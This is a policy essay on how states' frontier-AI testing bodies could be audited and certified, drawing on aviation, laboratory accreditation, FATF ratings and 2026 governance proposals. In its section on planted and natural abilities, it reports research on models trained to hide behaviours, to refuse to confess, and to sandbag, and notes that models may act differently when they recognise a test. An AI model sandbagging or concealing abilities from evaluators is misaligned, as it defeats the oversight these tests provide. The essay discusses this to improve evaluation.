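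Its wording is also weak for auditing. Standards bodies use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the network nearly always writes "should". The text also leaves open which steps a body with little money may skip, so an auditor could hardly mark a small state down for skipping one. In February NIST (2026) called the members' consensus on automated evaluations "preliminary" and promised that the US centre would keep advocating for American interests in the network. The members probably won't agree on a binding text soon.

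Auditors could use these documents to write a reasonable set of questions about qualifications, tools and how evaluations are conducted, but would find almost no basis in them for asking what a state must do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

### Accreditation and proficiency tests

Even good audit questions would mostly check records. A state could write its testing manual to match the questions, as some air navigation authorities have done with ICAO's. Laboratory accreditation partly addresses this problem by requiring a laboratory to demonstrate its competence by testing actual samples.

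A laboratory applies to a national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), for accreditation in a defined scope, for example measuring lead in drinking water. ISO/IEC 17025 requires it to compare its results with those of other laboratories where a suitable comparison exists. Usually, the organiser of a proficiency test sends identical samples to many laboratories. If each sample contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and one laboratory reports 16, the test reveals an error that the laboratory's own repeat measurements could miss, because it may have made them all with the same badly calibrated instrument.

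The laboratory must then find the cause and correct it. Under its draft policy on proficiency testing, UKAS (2026) would not accredit an applicant until the applicant had performed satisfactorily or dealt with the cause of a poor result. Accreditation bodies are also evaluated by peers from other countries before they may join a mutual recognition arrangement, under rules described by ILAC (2024), the body that then linked them worldwide. Members of the arrangement accept test results from one another's accredited laboratories, so exporters need not repeat tests in every market. Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026), which took over the arrangement in January, says that existing accreditations remain valid.

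If states organised AI testing by domain, a testing body could be accredited for cyber evaluations but not biological ones. Separate accreditation would be more useful to other governments than a single national score.

No suitable proficiency test for frontier AI exists yet. The network's joint tests compared methods, and ILAC counts a comparison as a proficiency test only if its purpose is to assess the participants. Where no proficiency test exists, accreditation bodies may accept such comparisons or other checks, such as repeated measurements. An AI testing body might therefore gain accreditation without ever having its results checked against a known answer.

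The second practical objection is that an audit result could be out of date after a few model releases, and ICAO's audit schedule would be far too slow for AI. ILAC's guidance on how often laboratories should take part in proficiency tests lists risk factors that include turnover of technical staff, unstable techniques, complex methods and the seriousness of the decisions that depend on the result. AI testing rates high on all of them. Laws and budgets change slowly enough for a visit every two or three years, but evaluators' skills might need a blind test twice a year. A state's certificate could lapse if it missed a round. UKAS also expects laboratories to revise their participation plans when their staff, methods or equipment change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise favours continuous assurance over occasional checks in its plan for auditing AI companies.

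Frequent tests would take up a larger share of evaluators' time at small bodies than at large ones. If each round occupied ten evaluators for three weeks, two rounds a year would take 60 person-weeks. That is a little over 1 percent of a year's work for a body with 100 evaluators and about an eighth for a body with ten. The organisers would also need new material for each round, since participants would remember the last one.

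### Rating rules and results separately

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, uses a different method to assess more than a country's paperwork. It gives each country two sets of ratings, which FATF (2022) describes in the methodology for its current round of evaluations.

The first set, for *technical compliance*, covers the FATF's 40 recommendations, which concern laws, powers and institutions. Assessors rate the country on each recommendation as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They weigh the importance of each gap rather than simply counting the criteria the country has met, so one serious gap can be enough for the lowest rating, while a gap in a minor part of the financial system may hardly matter.

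The second set, for *effectiveness*, covers 11 outcomes that a working system should achieve. One is that supervisors properly oversee banks and that banks report suspicious transactions. Another is that the state confiscates criminals' proceeds. Assessors rate effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low. The country must show that its system works, and if it offers no evidence, the assessors must conclude that it does not. They may use statistics but are warned that "a high level of outputs does not always contribute positively" to the outcome. Similarly, the number of evaluations an AI testing body has completed would not prove that it had found anything important.

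FATF assessors expect a country with poor laws to be ineffective, but they must not assume that a country with good laws is effective. The *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (FATF, 2022) found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36 percent in 2012, but only 10 percent had effective supervision. About half had adequate laws against anonymous shell companies, and 9 percent applied them effectively. The FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach to passing laws.

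Belgium's evaluation, which the FATF published in December 2025, shows the same pattern. Belgium's rules were compliant or largely compliant with 33 of the 40 recommendations, but the country reached only a moderate level on nine of the 11 outcomes, according to FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025). The contrast is particularly sharp in banking supervision, where Belgium received the top rating for both its regulation of financial institutions and its supervisors' powers, but a moderate rating for the outcome those powers are meant to produce.

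Rating outcomes separately also shows weaknesses that countries share. In ratings published by FATF, six of the first seven countries in the new round had only moderate results in supervising businesses outside finance, such as lawyers and estate agents. Five of those six did better at supervising banks and other financial firms.

An AI audit might rate a state on a few outcomes: whether its testers find dangerous abilities before the public gets the model, whether the findings reach people who can act in time, whether developers then fix the problem, and whether weights and test questions stay secret. Several of these depend on earlier ones, and the FATF warns assessors that a failure in one area can undo good work elsewhere. A state that found every danger but had no power to delay a release would do well at finding problems but badly at getting them fixed.

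This method's weakness is that it depends on judgement. The FATF's assessors decide what "substantial" means in each country, and the countries with the most at stake will dispute their decisions. Most of the AI outcomes would still have to be judged this way, because serious incidents are rare and a developer may fix a problem without saying so. But the first outcome, finding dangerous abilities, can be measured directly if someone already knows what there is to find.

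### Two states with the same score

Suppose auditors put 100 questions to each of two states, and each state answers 80 satisfactorily. Both have access laws, trained staff, secure computers and a written procedure for drawing out a model's abilities. The auditors then give each state a copy of a model in which they have secretly planted 20 abilities, such as breaking an invented cipher or exploiting a flaw in a program that exists only for the test. Each state has three weeks to report what the model can do.

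| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Audit questions satisfied | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Planted abilities found | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 45% |
| 95 percent Wilson interval | 70% to 97% | 26% to 66% |

The Wilson interval gives the range of true detection rates that would fit the result reasonably well. For a detection rate *p* on *n* abilities, with *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its limits are:

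(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give State A a range of 77 to 103 percent, though the true figure cannot exceed 100. This often happens when samples are small and results are near 0 or 100 percent.

The two intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The questions could not have revealed it, because both states had the same documents. Both teams would also leave tidy logs, even if they tested very differently. State B's evaluators may have followed their procedure exactly, trying each prompt once and taking a refusal or a muddled answer as proof that the model lacked the ability. State A's evaluators may have rephrased the request, given the model better tools and read its failed attempts to see how close it had come.

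If these detection rates held for a new model with three dangerous abilities, State A would find all three about 73 percent of the time (0.9³) and State B about 9 percent of the time (0.45³). A clean report from State B would give other countries very little assurance.

Twenty planted abilities are enough to distinguish these two states, but not two with closer detection rates. If one state found 15 and the other 12, the intervals would run from 53 to 89 percent and from 39 to 78 percent, and the auditors could not tell which state was better. To reliably detect a true difference between 75 and 60 percent, they would need to plant about 150 abilities for each state. A blind test of practical size can identify a weak testing body but cannot rank the competent ones, so publishing a league table from it would be a mistake.

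The auditors would also have to count false alarms, because a state that reported every ability it could think of would find all 20 planted ones. Some test models should have no planted abilities, and the states should not know which.

### Planted abilities and natural ones

The example assumes that a state good at finding planted abilities is also good at finding natural ones, which may not be true. Examiners usually plant an ability by *fine-tuning*, or extra training on a narrow set of examples. A natural ability develops through training on an enormous variety of material and is probably connected to many of the model's other abilities.

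Narrow training can make a trait easier to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 models with planted traits, such as false beliefs or a secret word. Researchers can run the altered model and the original on the same unrelated text, average the differences in their internal activity, and translate the result into words, which often reveal the subject of the extra training. A state that recognised the original model could use this method to find the planted abilities without testing for them. No such shortcut exists for abilities the original model already had.

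Planting a hidden rule in a model can also damage the model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined models that other researchers had released with hidden rules planted in them. On a scale where the original model scores 100, one group scored about 86 for conversation quality and 47 for how natural its written reasoning looked. In a second set of 19 models, a tool that reads a model's intermediate calculations worked better on those that had stayed closest to the original. Damage may therefore make a planted trait harder to find with some tools, while the traces of narrow training make it easier to find with others, and an examiner cannot correct for both with a simple adjustment.

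The planting method also affects the results. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 hidden behaviours in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. The behaviours were tendencies, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, rather than abilities, but the techniques are similar. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses at what was hidden. With its best tool, the agent succeeded in 58 percent of runs overall, and in 87 percent on one group of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. Most of the tool's advantage disappeared on models that had learned from sample conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A state could look excellent or mediocre depending on how the examiner prepared the models, so auditors should compare only states that took the same test in the same round.

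Wang and colleagues recommend a better way to plant a trait, which is to train the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of plain imitation, and then average the altered weights with the original ones. Averaging restores much of the model's normal behaviour but somewhat weakens the planted trait. Wang and colleagues also suggest checking the model's general knowledge, conversation and naturalness before using it, which is a sensible minimum for an official test.

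The abilities planted in test models would have to be harmless stand-ins, because it would be irresponsible to train a model to design a real pathogen and send copies to 20 governments. Skill at finding a stand-in such as an invented cipher may not carry over to biology, where evaluators need subject knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer.

Examiners could instead train a model to hide an ability it already has, so that only the hiding is artificial. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a blind exercise of this kind, run by the UK institute with two partners. One team prepared five models, and another could not reliably tell which were underperforming on purpose. If strong evaluators fail such a test, it cannot separate good testing bodies from bad ones. Their failure would still be a useful warning to any government inclined to certify that a model lacks an ability, especially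 as ordinary models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

For these reasons, a blind test is better evidence of failure than of success. A state that finds only nine of 20 planted abilities is probably poor at finding natural ones, because planting leaves clues that make abilities easier to find. Finding 18 is a necessary check, but the state might still miss a real danger.

### Who would do the auditing

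The third practical objection is that qualified auditors are scarce. Governments already struggle to pay the few people who can test frontier models, and an audit programme would take some of them away from testing. ICAO has trouble finding enough auditors even though aviation has a much larger pool of experienced inspectors.

As one remedy, Koivula and Tlaie would have AI companies pay into a common fund, with each contributing, for instance, 0.05 percent of what it invests in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for a top company. The fund would select and pay the assessors, rotate those who had worked with one company for a set period, and require them to have a record of testing and good internal security. Formal accreditation would follow once standards existed. A single company's contribution could exceed the US centre's current budget of about $15 million,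 so the fund would be large enough to attract people. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns of the risks when a company pays its own auditor.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Washington think tank Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federal body that would accredit private AI auditors against minimum standards, fund them through fees from companies that opt in, and assign them to audits so that no developer can choose its own. This would give governments a register of vetted auditors, which could also supply the auditors of states.

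The clearinghouse has drawbacks as a source of auditors for other governments. It would be an American agency, so the states under audit might object to a list that the US government controls. According to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence, yet the clearinghouse would be under direct government oversight. Opt-in fees are also unreliable, because the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason not to join.

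A firm on the register would also have a conflict of interest if it made its living evaluating models for developers and then audited the state body that tests those developers' models. Its staff would have a commercial reason to go easy on a lenient regulator or to find fault with a strict one. Having a neutral party assign the firms helps, but the programme would also need to bar firms with recent contracts in that state's industry.

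Neither proposal would produce experts quickly. Accreditation may even reduce the supply at first, because some capable people will lack the required record. Steady funding should draw more people into the work over several years, but in the meantime the audits would have to use fewer experts.

Blind tests would help save specialists' time, because preparing one takes about the same work however many states take it. Suppose a site visit needs four specialists for two weeks. Visiting 20 states would then take 160 specialist-weeks. If a blind test took 40 specialist-weeks to prepare and two per state to mark, testing all 20 states would take 80 specialist-weeks.

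Much of the rest does not need AI specialists. A lawyer can establish whether a testing body has a right of access and whether the government can delay a release. An accountant can read the budget and the financial declarations, and a security engineer can inspect the computers. According to UK AISI, France's institute advises evaluators with little time to start with light tests and go deeper only where the results give reason to. Auditors could likewise send their scarcest experts first to states that did badly in the blind test or whose results other governments already rely on.

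## Who could certify states' AI testing, and what certification would bring

An audit of states' testing capacity needs an organisation to run it and consequences that states care about. In aviation, ICAO runs the audits, while the United States and the EU impose the most serious consequences. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes combining the two for AI. Governments would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify states, rather than companies or models, and participating states would restrict trade with uncertified states.

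### The proposed International AI Organization

The IAIO would cover only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues leave out systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services, because they expect arms control to take much longer. The organisation would write minimum standards with national regulators and companies, then check whether each state had put them into law and could reliably enforce them, probably by rating outcomes as the FATF does.

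Under one possible set of standards, a state would license data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, companies that train models using more than a certain amount of computing (10²⁴ operations, for example), and the training and release of each such model. A company would have to describe a planned model to its regulator before training it, and a data centre could not sell computing power to an unlicensed company. Regulators would have to keep revising the computing threshold as algorithms improve. If training became ten times more efficient, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need only 10²³ and would no longer require a licence.

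Participating states would bar imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those states. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, makes the import ban one of the standards a state must meet to be certified. The export ban is optional.

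Making the ban a condition of certification is meant to solve a familiar problem with sanctions, which is that each state would rather leave them to the others. Suppose ten states take part and one of them stops regulating its developers. Each of the other nine that bans the tenth state's products loses $50 million a year in trade, and its ban gives each of the nine $20 million in added safety. If all nine impose the ban, each gains $180 million and loses $50 million. But any one of them could save its $50 million by staying out and would give up only $20 million in safety. If a state that stays out also loses its own certificate, and with it perhaps $500 million in trade with the rest, it will join the ban. A government that wanted leniency would have to persuade the others to change the rule.

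Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch, since governments must commit in advance to punishing states they may depend on. It could also fail if a state with a very large market left, because its trading partners would have to either bar its products or lose their own certificates. The arrangement might then fall back to voluntary bans or collapse. Some rules under the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, already require states to write enforcement into their own laws, and Trager and colleagues report that this has worked well.

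A state too small to run its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies. The organisation would do the technical work, but the state would still have to impose any penalties. This would be cheaper than building a national agency, and other countries might find the results more credible. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared his agency's inspections to those of an elevator company. People would trust a notice less if it said the building's owner had inspected the elevator.

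The aviation precedent is weaker than the proposal suggests. When the FAA gives a country a Category 2 rating because its oversight falls short of ICAO standards, the country's airlines can continue existing flights to the United States but cannot expand them. Trager and colleagues write that the FAA can prohibit those airlines from operating there, which is closer to how the EU's bans work. They also cite a fall in airline accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite enormous growth in traffic, but ICAO started compulsory audits only in 1999. Their figure for the FATF's success counts countries with satisfactory rules, and far fewer had effective supervision. Their better evidence is a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

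### Why a ban is easier to enforce on aircraft than on models

An airliner has to land at an airport the government controls, but a frontier model can reach people through a website, inside a product built with it, or as a free download if the developer has published its weights. An import ban would work differently in each case.

A government could probably restrict paid online access more effectively than other kinds of access. It could order payment firms, app stores and cloud providers to stop dealing with the developer, and most businesses would obey. The ban would not keep the model out, because private users could still get round it with software that makes their connection appear to come from another country. But it would cost a commercial developer much of its revenue in that market, which gives the developer's home government a reason to seek certification.

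Goods made with the help of AI are a much harder case. Suppose a car contains 200 parts from different suppliers, and 2 percent of suppliers used a model from an uncertified state at some point in their design work. The chance that none of the 200 did is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 percent, so a strict ban would cover nearly every car. Enforcing it would also be almost impossible, because a customs officer cannot tell from a finished part whether an engineer asked a model for advice. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products. They point to the timber trade, where auditors trace certified wood through the whole supply chain, and to new standards for marking digital files. Those methods might work for a file that a model produced, but not for the advice it gave. A workable ban would have to cover only models and services sold directly.

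An import ban cannot keep out published model weights, because anyone can copy them. The developer also loses little revenue when a government forbids the download. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so if China stayed outside the scheme, people in every certified state could still use those models.

The ban would also put no pressure on most of the states that an audit of testing capacity might cover. Nearly every country has an airline or wants one, so almost every government has something to lose from a poor aviation safety rating. Most countries, however, have no frontier AI developer. Under the proposal, a country's exporters could use AI from any certified state, even if their own government couldn't test a model. A government without developers therefore wouldn't need a certificate to protect its exports, though it might want one for other reasons.

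### What else certification could offer

| Consequence | Who could apply it | What it could achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | States with many paying customers | Push the home states of commercial developers to regulate them | Little effect on downloads or on states without developers |
| Chip exports | The few states that control the supply of advanced chips | Slow the training of new frontier models in uncertified states | No effect on chips already delivered or on published weights |
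| Access to models before release | Developers and their home governments | Give competent testing bodies time to find dangers and warn others | The home government can withdraw access |
| Acceptance of test results | Any government | Spare developers repeated tests and make a small state's work count abroad | If an accepted test misses a danger, every government that relied on it misses it too |

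Chips are easier to control than software because only one owner can have a given chip at a time and few companies can make the advanced ones. But running a model takes far less computing than training it, so a state that could not buy enough chips to build a frontier model might still run one that others had published or its spies had stolen. Trager and colleagues describe certification as necessary for chip exports but probably not sufficient, since governments already restrict these exports for other reasons. A state that spent years building a good testing body could still be refused chips because the exporter regarded it as a rival.

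Pre-release access would help a testing body more, and certification could help decide who gets it. Developers have reason to worry that a government team might leak an unreleased model. A certificate showing that the team had secure computers and competent staff would remove some of that worry. However, it could not stop the government of the country where the developer works from restricting access. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the US Commerce Department required Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three months later the White House asked developers to withhold models from the UK's AI Security Institute, which would probably have passed any reasonable audit of its staff.

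Accepting another state's test results is the closest equivalent to Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, and it needs no customs officers or export licences. Suppose ten governments each want to test a new model for three weeks, and each test occupies four of the developer's engineers. The developer would spend 120 engineer-weeks. If all ten governments agreed to rely on two certified testing bodies, it would spend 24.

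This saving reduces safety. A team that finds 90 percent of a model's dangerous abilities misses one in ten. If a second team is equally good and its mistakes are independent of the first's, the two together miss only one in a hundred. In practice their mistakes would overlap, because testing bodies share software and methods, but a second team would probably still catch some abilities the first missed. Governments should therefore agree to rely on results from at least two certified bodies, not just the first to test the model.

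### Whether trade law allows the bans

A state whose products were shut out could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members have promised not to discriminate arbitrarily against one another's goods and services. Trager and colleagues conclude that the bans are compatible with trade law on their face. WTO agreements let members restrict trade where necessary to protect life or health. Their security clauses also let a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Trager and colleagues add that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI at all.

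The bans might still have to pass the WTO's necessity test. A panel would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the bans contribute to it and how far they restrict trade, and would ask whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues are confident about the importance of the aim and think the bans would probably pass the rest of the test "as long as they are effective at mitigating risks from AI".

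That condition is hard to meet, at least for the broader ban. A car designed with help from an uncertified state's model is physically the same as any other car, and Trager and colleagues claim only that the exceptions "arguably" extend to how a product was made. A panel could reasonably doubt that keeping the car out protects anyone. The complaining state could also propose letting a competent body test the model itself, wherever the developer trained it. The EU does something similar when it exempts a well-run airline from a country-wide ban.

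Another WTO agreement, on technical barriers to trade, favours rules based on international standards, and Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could supply them. The IAIO has not been created, and existing guidance on testing is too tentative to serve as such standards. Standards written by a few allies would probably carry less weight than ones that every state had a chance to shape. Aviation authorities have less trouble here because foreign airlines already need their permission to fly.

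### Possible certifiers

A UN agency would be the most widely accepted. ICAO's 193 members voted for its audits, so they can hardly claim that a rival imposed them. But Trager and colleagues doubt that the IAIO should belong to the UN. The five permanent members of the Security Council broadly agree on what they want from aviation and from the control of nuclear weapons, but not on AI, and their disputes could paralyse the organisation. It could instead be an independent non-profit, like ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, or a partnership between governments and private organisations, like the vaccine alliance Gavi. Its board could copy the IAEA's, which reserves seats for the ten members currently most advanced in nuclear technology. Reserving seats for the leading AI states would give them a reason to join, though the board would also need members from countries that only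 use AI.

Trager and colleagues hoped that governments could agree on the structure within six months of a global summit, and noted that the Chicago Convention took about a month to negotiate. Three years later, no such organisation exists. The drafters in Chicago also had an easier task, because most governments wanted international flights and needed common rules to get them, whereas a government can have AI models without any agreement.

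A coalition of like-minded states could start sooner. Its members would be more willing to share secrets, and to trust one another's judgement when they could not. Other states might see its certificates as a way of favouring friends, but a coalition can grow. The G7 set up the FATF quickly, and its ratings now cover most of the world. Trager and colleagues also suggest that the threat of a smaller coalition could encourage states to agree on a global body, since those left out would have no say in the coalition's rules.

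The United States could also rate other countries' testing on its own, as the FAA rates their oversight of airlines. It has several of the leading developers and great influence over the supply of chips, so its ratings would have immediate effect. Trager and colleagues expect some leading states to want such a programme if they know things about AI that they would rather not share. But the conflict of interest would be worse than in aviation. When the FAA rates Thailand, it judges a regulator of Thai airlines, whereas in rating the UK's testing body the United States would be judging people whose main work is finding faults in American products. If a body reported embarrassing results, the United States could put its rating under review, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the review was justified.

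Testing bodies could also review one another, as laboratory accreditation bodies already do. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, runs a similar system in which testing organisations review their peers and, in return, countries may not repeat tests that another member has already done. Peer review would draw on the few people who understand the work. If four specialists visited each of ten bodies for two weeks every other year, the five visits a year would take 40 specialist-weeks, or four from each body.

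Reviewers may be too lenient with each other. In a group of ten, this year's reviewer is likely to be reviewed soon by a colleague of the people it criticised. The members of the existing international network also depend on each other for joint tests and shared software. They could reduce the problem by publishing the reviews, forbidding any two bodies to review each other, and having an outside laboratory prepare the blind tests.

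Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, uses the history of the internet to argue for a network of AI testing institutes. No single organisation runs the internet. One body writes technical standards, regional registries hand out address numbers, and ICANN coordinates domain names. After the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, incident-response teams multiplied in different countries and industries, and in 1990 they formed a forum called FIRST to exchange what they learned. Komaitis wants AI testing to grow in the same way, with many institutes whose results are comparable. A researcher in Nairobi, for example, might notice risks in local languages or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

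The comparison is weakened, as Komaitis partly concedes, because AI is far more concentrated than the internet was. A response team can study a worm that has infected its own network, but a testing institute needs a company's permission to examine an unreleased model. Komaitis proposes accrediting institutes that prove they have the skill and security to handle frontier systems, and agreeing on routes to controlled access. Such accreditation is close to an audit of testing capacity. Somebody would have to decide which institutes pass, so even a distributed network would need a small central body with the authority to refuse accreditation.

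### Shared testing bodies

A regional testing body would in one respect make more sense for AI than for aviation. Shared aviation inspectors have to travel to each country's aircraft, but a frontier model is the same everywhere, so one evaluation can serve every member. IFP estimated that a minimal centre would cost $26 million a year, so ten governments splitting the cost would pay $2.6 million each. A shared body could also ask developers for access on behalf of a larger market and still test safeguards in each member's languages.

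The EU's AI Office already does this for 27 countries, and it has legal powers that few other regions could create. Elsewhere, a shared body would probably test models and advise, leaving its members to decide what to do with the results. Each member would therefore need a law that lets it act on a finding and, as in aviation, someone able to question the report. An auditor could examine the shared body once, then briefly check that each member has both. If the main audit took eight person-weeks and each national check took two, auditing ten countries would take 28 person-weeks instead of 80.

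States that share a testing laboratory would have to decide beforehand whether to share one rating as well, as the Eastern Caribbean countries do in aviation. Separate ratings would be fairer in AI, because a country that has passed a good law should not lose its certificate because a neighbour has not. A serious failure in the laboratory would still affect them all.

### The initiatives of 2026

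Governments and companies made several proposals for international cooperation on AI in 2026, but none clearly provides for examining how well states test models. In May, OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's statement of its plans, that an international organisation should help coordinate the leading AI efforts, partly so that the world could slow frontier development when needed.

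SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that in July Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for a forum to set standards, analyse capabilities impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. The Trager proposal would ban imports from uncertified states, which would not affect countries without AI developers. Altman's proposal would affect them too, because it would withhold the technology itself. But the forum would have to decide who was following the rules, and an American-led body that controlled access to American models would have great power over everyone else.

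*Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, another OpenAI text from June, comes closer to the idea of certifying testing bodies. It describes a network of capable national institutions that share methods and "recognize trusted evidence". It also announces OpenAI's part in founding the Appia Foundation, which will turn standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. These criteria apply to models, infrastructure and applications. They could help one institution read another's report, but would not establish that the other institution was competent.

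Anthropic's June proposal, *When AI builds itself*, had a different purpose. It asks for ways to verify that developers around the world have slowed down or paused, so that none could use a pause to get ahead in secret. Anthropic did not propose an international organisation and left open who would adjudicate, though some commentators treated the proposal as a plan for a new regime. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, called it "an unprecedented regime of AI arms control". The verification would check developers, and a state that is excellent at detecting secret training runs could still be poor at finding out what a model can do.

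The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for governments to have the power to block or reverse the release of models that independent assessors judge too dangerous, according to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026). If the United States passed such a law, auditors could find much more to approve of there. Anthropic (2026) wrote its policy framework mainly for the US government and encouraged other governments to adapt it to their "capacity and authority". Without an outside audit, each government would judge its own capacity.

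On 16 July, 29 countries signed a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, in Shanghai, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and 10 African countries. China says the organisation aims to promote cooperation and global governance in AI, which could include audits but does not commit anyone to them. If it began certifying states, there could be two sets of certificates, one from Shanghai and one from a Western coalition, and countries that buy from both sides would have to decide which to believe.

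In September the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It proposes that UN members explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models reach certain levels of capability. Of the 2026 texts, it comes closest to an AI version of ICAO, but it does not specify whether the institution would verify the conduct of companies, the work of regulators, or both. It also calls for countries in all regions to have access to "trusted evaluation", which small states could get from a shared testing body or by accepting results from abroad. More than 30 countries had signed by mid-October, according to Komaitis. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were not among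 the first signatories.

The UK, France, Japan, six other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris declaration on 9 November. It commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold test results and testing tools. If two governments publish findings on the same model in the same format, outsiders will at least be able to see where they disagree. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The criticism seems fair, since developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the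 risk".

Both the September call and the Paris declaration would have developers open their models to "qualified" evaluators, but neither sets out how an evaluator qualifies. The G7's discussion of "trusted partners" in June raises a similar problem, because someone has to decide which partners to trust. Certifying testing bodies could fill this gap without any new powers over trade. Developers would know which teams they had promised to admit, and governments seeking access would know what testing capacity they had to build.

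| Initiative | Nearest type of certifier | Whom it would check |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum (July) | One powerful state and its partners | Countries and companies that want the technology |
| OpenAI's network of national institutions (June) | Mutual recognition among testing bodies | Models and applications |
| Anthropic's verified slowdown (June) | None proposed | Developers |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (July) | A treaty organisation | Not settled |
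| Finland and Norway's call (September) | A UN or other global body | Not settled; companies would face independent evaluation |
| Paris declaration (November) | A coalition using the existing network | Developers |

### Rivals and their auditors

Almost every state regulates an aviation industry, so states that accept an audit also benefit when their neighbours do. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, are mostly in two rival countries, the United States and China. The United States would not welcome Chinese auditors at its testing centre, where they might learn what an unreleased model can do, and China would probably refuse American auditors too.

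Trager and colleagues reply that the IAIO would not need to enter any company, because national regulators would inspect their own developers and the IAIO would inspect only the regulators. The regulators would act as a "firewall" around commercial and military secrets. Where a standard depended on secret knowledge, a state could recommend it without giving the technical reasons. The IAIO could also borrow the IAEA's methods for handling national intelligence, such as confidentiality agreements, a small number of cleared staff and private briefings for the director general. States that still refused could run their own assessments. The great powers also share an interest in avoiding a global catastrophe and in preventing small groups from threatening them with a published model.

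The firewall would protect secrets better in an audit of a state's laws than in an audit of its testing skill, because the second kind requires a team's evaluation logs. Blind tests avoid most of this problem. The examiners could build the test model from published weights, so neither the American nor the Chinese team would have to show them any domestic developer's work. Each team would still reveal something about its methods, and a government might prefer no score to a bad one.

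It would be harder to enforce certification against a great power that declines to take part. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that complying governments could not enforce a pause on "recalcitrant governments of sufficient size and power". An import ban has the same problem. If the United States stayed uncertified, the other members would have to cut their businesses off from many of the best models, which most seem unlikely to do. Because enforcement is a condition of membership, the scheme would then lose members.

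Certification that depends less on bans could begin without the two leading powers. The UK, the EU, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Singapore have testing bodies whose results other governments might want to use, and they could submit to audits and blind tests without anyone's permission. Their certificates would help a country such as Kenya decide whose evaluations to rely on, but would not give any of these bodies the right to examine an American model before release.

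Britain will be able to raise the subject with the United States and China when it takes over the presidency of the G20, to which both belong. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to use the presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. Britain would have to accept an audit itself to propose them credibly.
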